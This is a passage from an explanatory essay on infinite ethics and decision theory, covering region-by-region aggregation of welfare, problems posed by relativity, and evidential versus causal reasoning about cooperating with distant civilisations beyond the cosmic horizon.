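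Frank Arntzenius, in *Utilitarianism, Decision Theory and Eternity* (2014), and Hayden Wilkinson, in *Infinite Aggregation: Expanded Addition* (2021), develop an approach that takes distant people into account. We start with a small region and expand it, adding up the difference between two outcomes as we go. If the total eventually stays positive, the first outcome is better. When the outcomes of a choice are uncertain, Arntzenius works out the expected welfare at each place before adding over the expanding region.

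This solves the problem for the launch. Everything the ship causes happens within the affectable universe, which has a finite number of galaxies and presumably enough energy for only a finite number of lives. Once the growing region includes all of it, the difference stays at 54. The only thing people at home need to know about what lies farther out is that the launch makes no difference there. The event horizon therefore keeps infinite populations from affecting how we compare our ordinary choices, at least if acts matter only through what they cause.

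The approach has more trouble with outcomes that differ in infinitely many places. Suppose an endless row of planets alternates between those with happy people and those with miserable people. The same people could be rearranged, without changing anyone's welfare, so that two planets in every three have happy people. Adding up welfare by region makes the second arrangement better, although it is better for nobody. Wilkinson accepts this consequence. Comparing worlds person by person would avoid it but would leave us unable to compare many realistic pairs of worlds.

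Relativity makes it hard even to say how the region should grow, because observers in relative motion disagree about distances and which events happen at the same time. Suppose, ignoring the expansion of space, that two waves of settlers leave Earth in opposite directions at almost the speed of light and never stop. By Earth's clocks, the eastbound wave produces one happy life a year (+1) and the westbound wave one miserable life a year (−1), so the total up to any date on Earth's calendar is 0.

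An observer passes Earth at the moment of departure, heading east at 0.6 times the speed of light. If Earth dates an event to year t, this observer dates it to year t/2 if it is in the eastbound wave and year 2t if it is in the westbound wave. By year 100 on the observer's calendar, there have been 200 happy lives in the eastbound wave and 50 miserable ones in the westbound wave, so the total is +150 and rising. An observer heading west at the same speed gets −150 by year 100 on their own calendar. The two observers therefore disagree about whether the waves are better than nothing, even though they agree about every life.

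We could use the frame in which the cosmic microwave background looks the same in every direction. Astronomers can identify that frame easily, but it is unclear why the goodness of a world should depend on it. The three observers would agree if the waves ended, because they would all eventually count the same finite set of lives.

### Choosing alongside distant agents

Everything so far assumes that K is independent of what we do. We can't cause anything in a galaxy 30 billion light years away, but someone there may face a decision like ours and reason about it as we do. Our choice would then be evidence about theirs.

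The expected utility formula in the first section weights each outcome o by P_A(o), its probability given act A. Decision theorists disagree about what this probability is. In **causal decision theory**, it measures how likely A is to bring o about. In **evidential decision theory**, it is the ordinary conditional probability of o given that one does A. The two theories usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

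Suppose that people on Earth care most about forests, and a civilisation beyond our horizon cares most about music. For a cost of 1, each can set aside part of its own region for what the other values, which is worth 5 to the other. Neither will ever find out what the other did. Let p be the probability that they give if we give, and q the probability that they give if we don't. In evidential decision theory, the values for us are

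giving: 5p − 1

not giving: 5q

so we should give if p − q is more than 1/5. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, giving is worth 3 and not giving 1.5. If p is 0.55 and q is 0.45, they are worth 1.75 and 2.25, and we should keep our resources. In causal decision theory, the probability that they give is some fixed number r, which our choice can't alter. Giving is worth 5r − 1 and not giving 5r, so we should never give.

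Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues for giving on a much larger scale, building on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. According to this idea, people who know that they reason alike should expect to make the same choice and should pick the one that is best if everybody makes it. In a big enough universe, many agents will reason this way, and each does better by its own standards if they all act on a compromise between their values.

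To act on this, we have to know roughly what distant agents value. We can't ask them, but biologists and economists could study which values tend to evolve in intelligent social species. Their conclusions would rest on the history of a single planet, and no evidence from the distant agents could ever reach us to correct them.

### Whether the correlation is strong enough

The gap between p and q is even harder to estimate. An exact duplicate in the same situation would choose as we do, which makes the gap 1. But a duplicate also has our values, so neither of us gains by promoting the other's. We have more to gain from beings who value different things, but they are likely to think differently too, which would make the gap smaller.

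Hofstadter tested superrationality in 1983 on 20 of his friends, many of whom worked with logic and mathematics. Without conferring, each chose once whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with all the others. They would have got $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected. Only six cooperated, earning $15 each, while the 14 defectors got $43 each. Since even people who shared a culture and a friend chose differently, it is hard to be confident that strangers in another galaxy would match our choices more closely. However, the experiment didn't measure how far any one person's choice was evidence about another's.

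Some philosophers doubt that any correlation would remain at the moment of choice. In Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, an agent who already knows their own beliefs and motives learns little more from seeing what they do. If our choices are correlated with those of distant agents through these beliefs and motives, we can take that evidence into account before deciding, and p and q end up nearly equal. A defender of the correlation can reply that people often don't know how they will reason until they have finished. There might also be agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do, which would count against giving.

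A weak correlation can still matter if enough agents are involved. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use this in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), which is about altruists who are unsure which decision theory is right. Suppose that a gift costs 1 and that 1,000 other civilisations could each make a similar gift, worth 5 by our standards. If our giving raises the probability that each of them gives by only 0.01, the evidential value of giving is

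1,000 × 0.01 × 5 − 1 = 49

In causal decision theory, giving still loses 1, however many civilisations there are. Someone who is 90% confident in causal decision theory, and who weights each theory's result by their confidence in it, gets 0.1 × 49 − 0.9 × 1 = 4, so they should give. With one civilisation instead of 1,000, the result is about −1.

Causal decision theorists can object that good news about distant galaxies is no reason to make our own part of the universe worse. They can also question whether units of value are comparable across the two decision theories. The wager also resembles the gambles in the argument about fanaticism, since a small credence in evidential decision theory can outweigh everything else if there are enough distant agents.

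In an infinite universe with infinitely many correlated agents, the horizon no longer keeps the stakes finite. Bostrom noticed that this might avoid paralysis, because someone who sees themselves as choosing for a whole class of similar agents would be choosing between outcomes that differ infinitely. But those outcomes would differ in infinitely many places, so we would still have to compare them by adding up value region by region, in whichever frame we had chosen.
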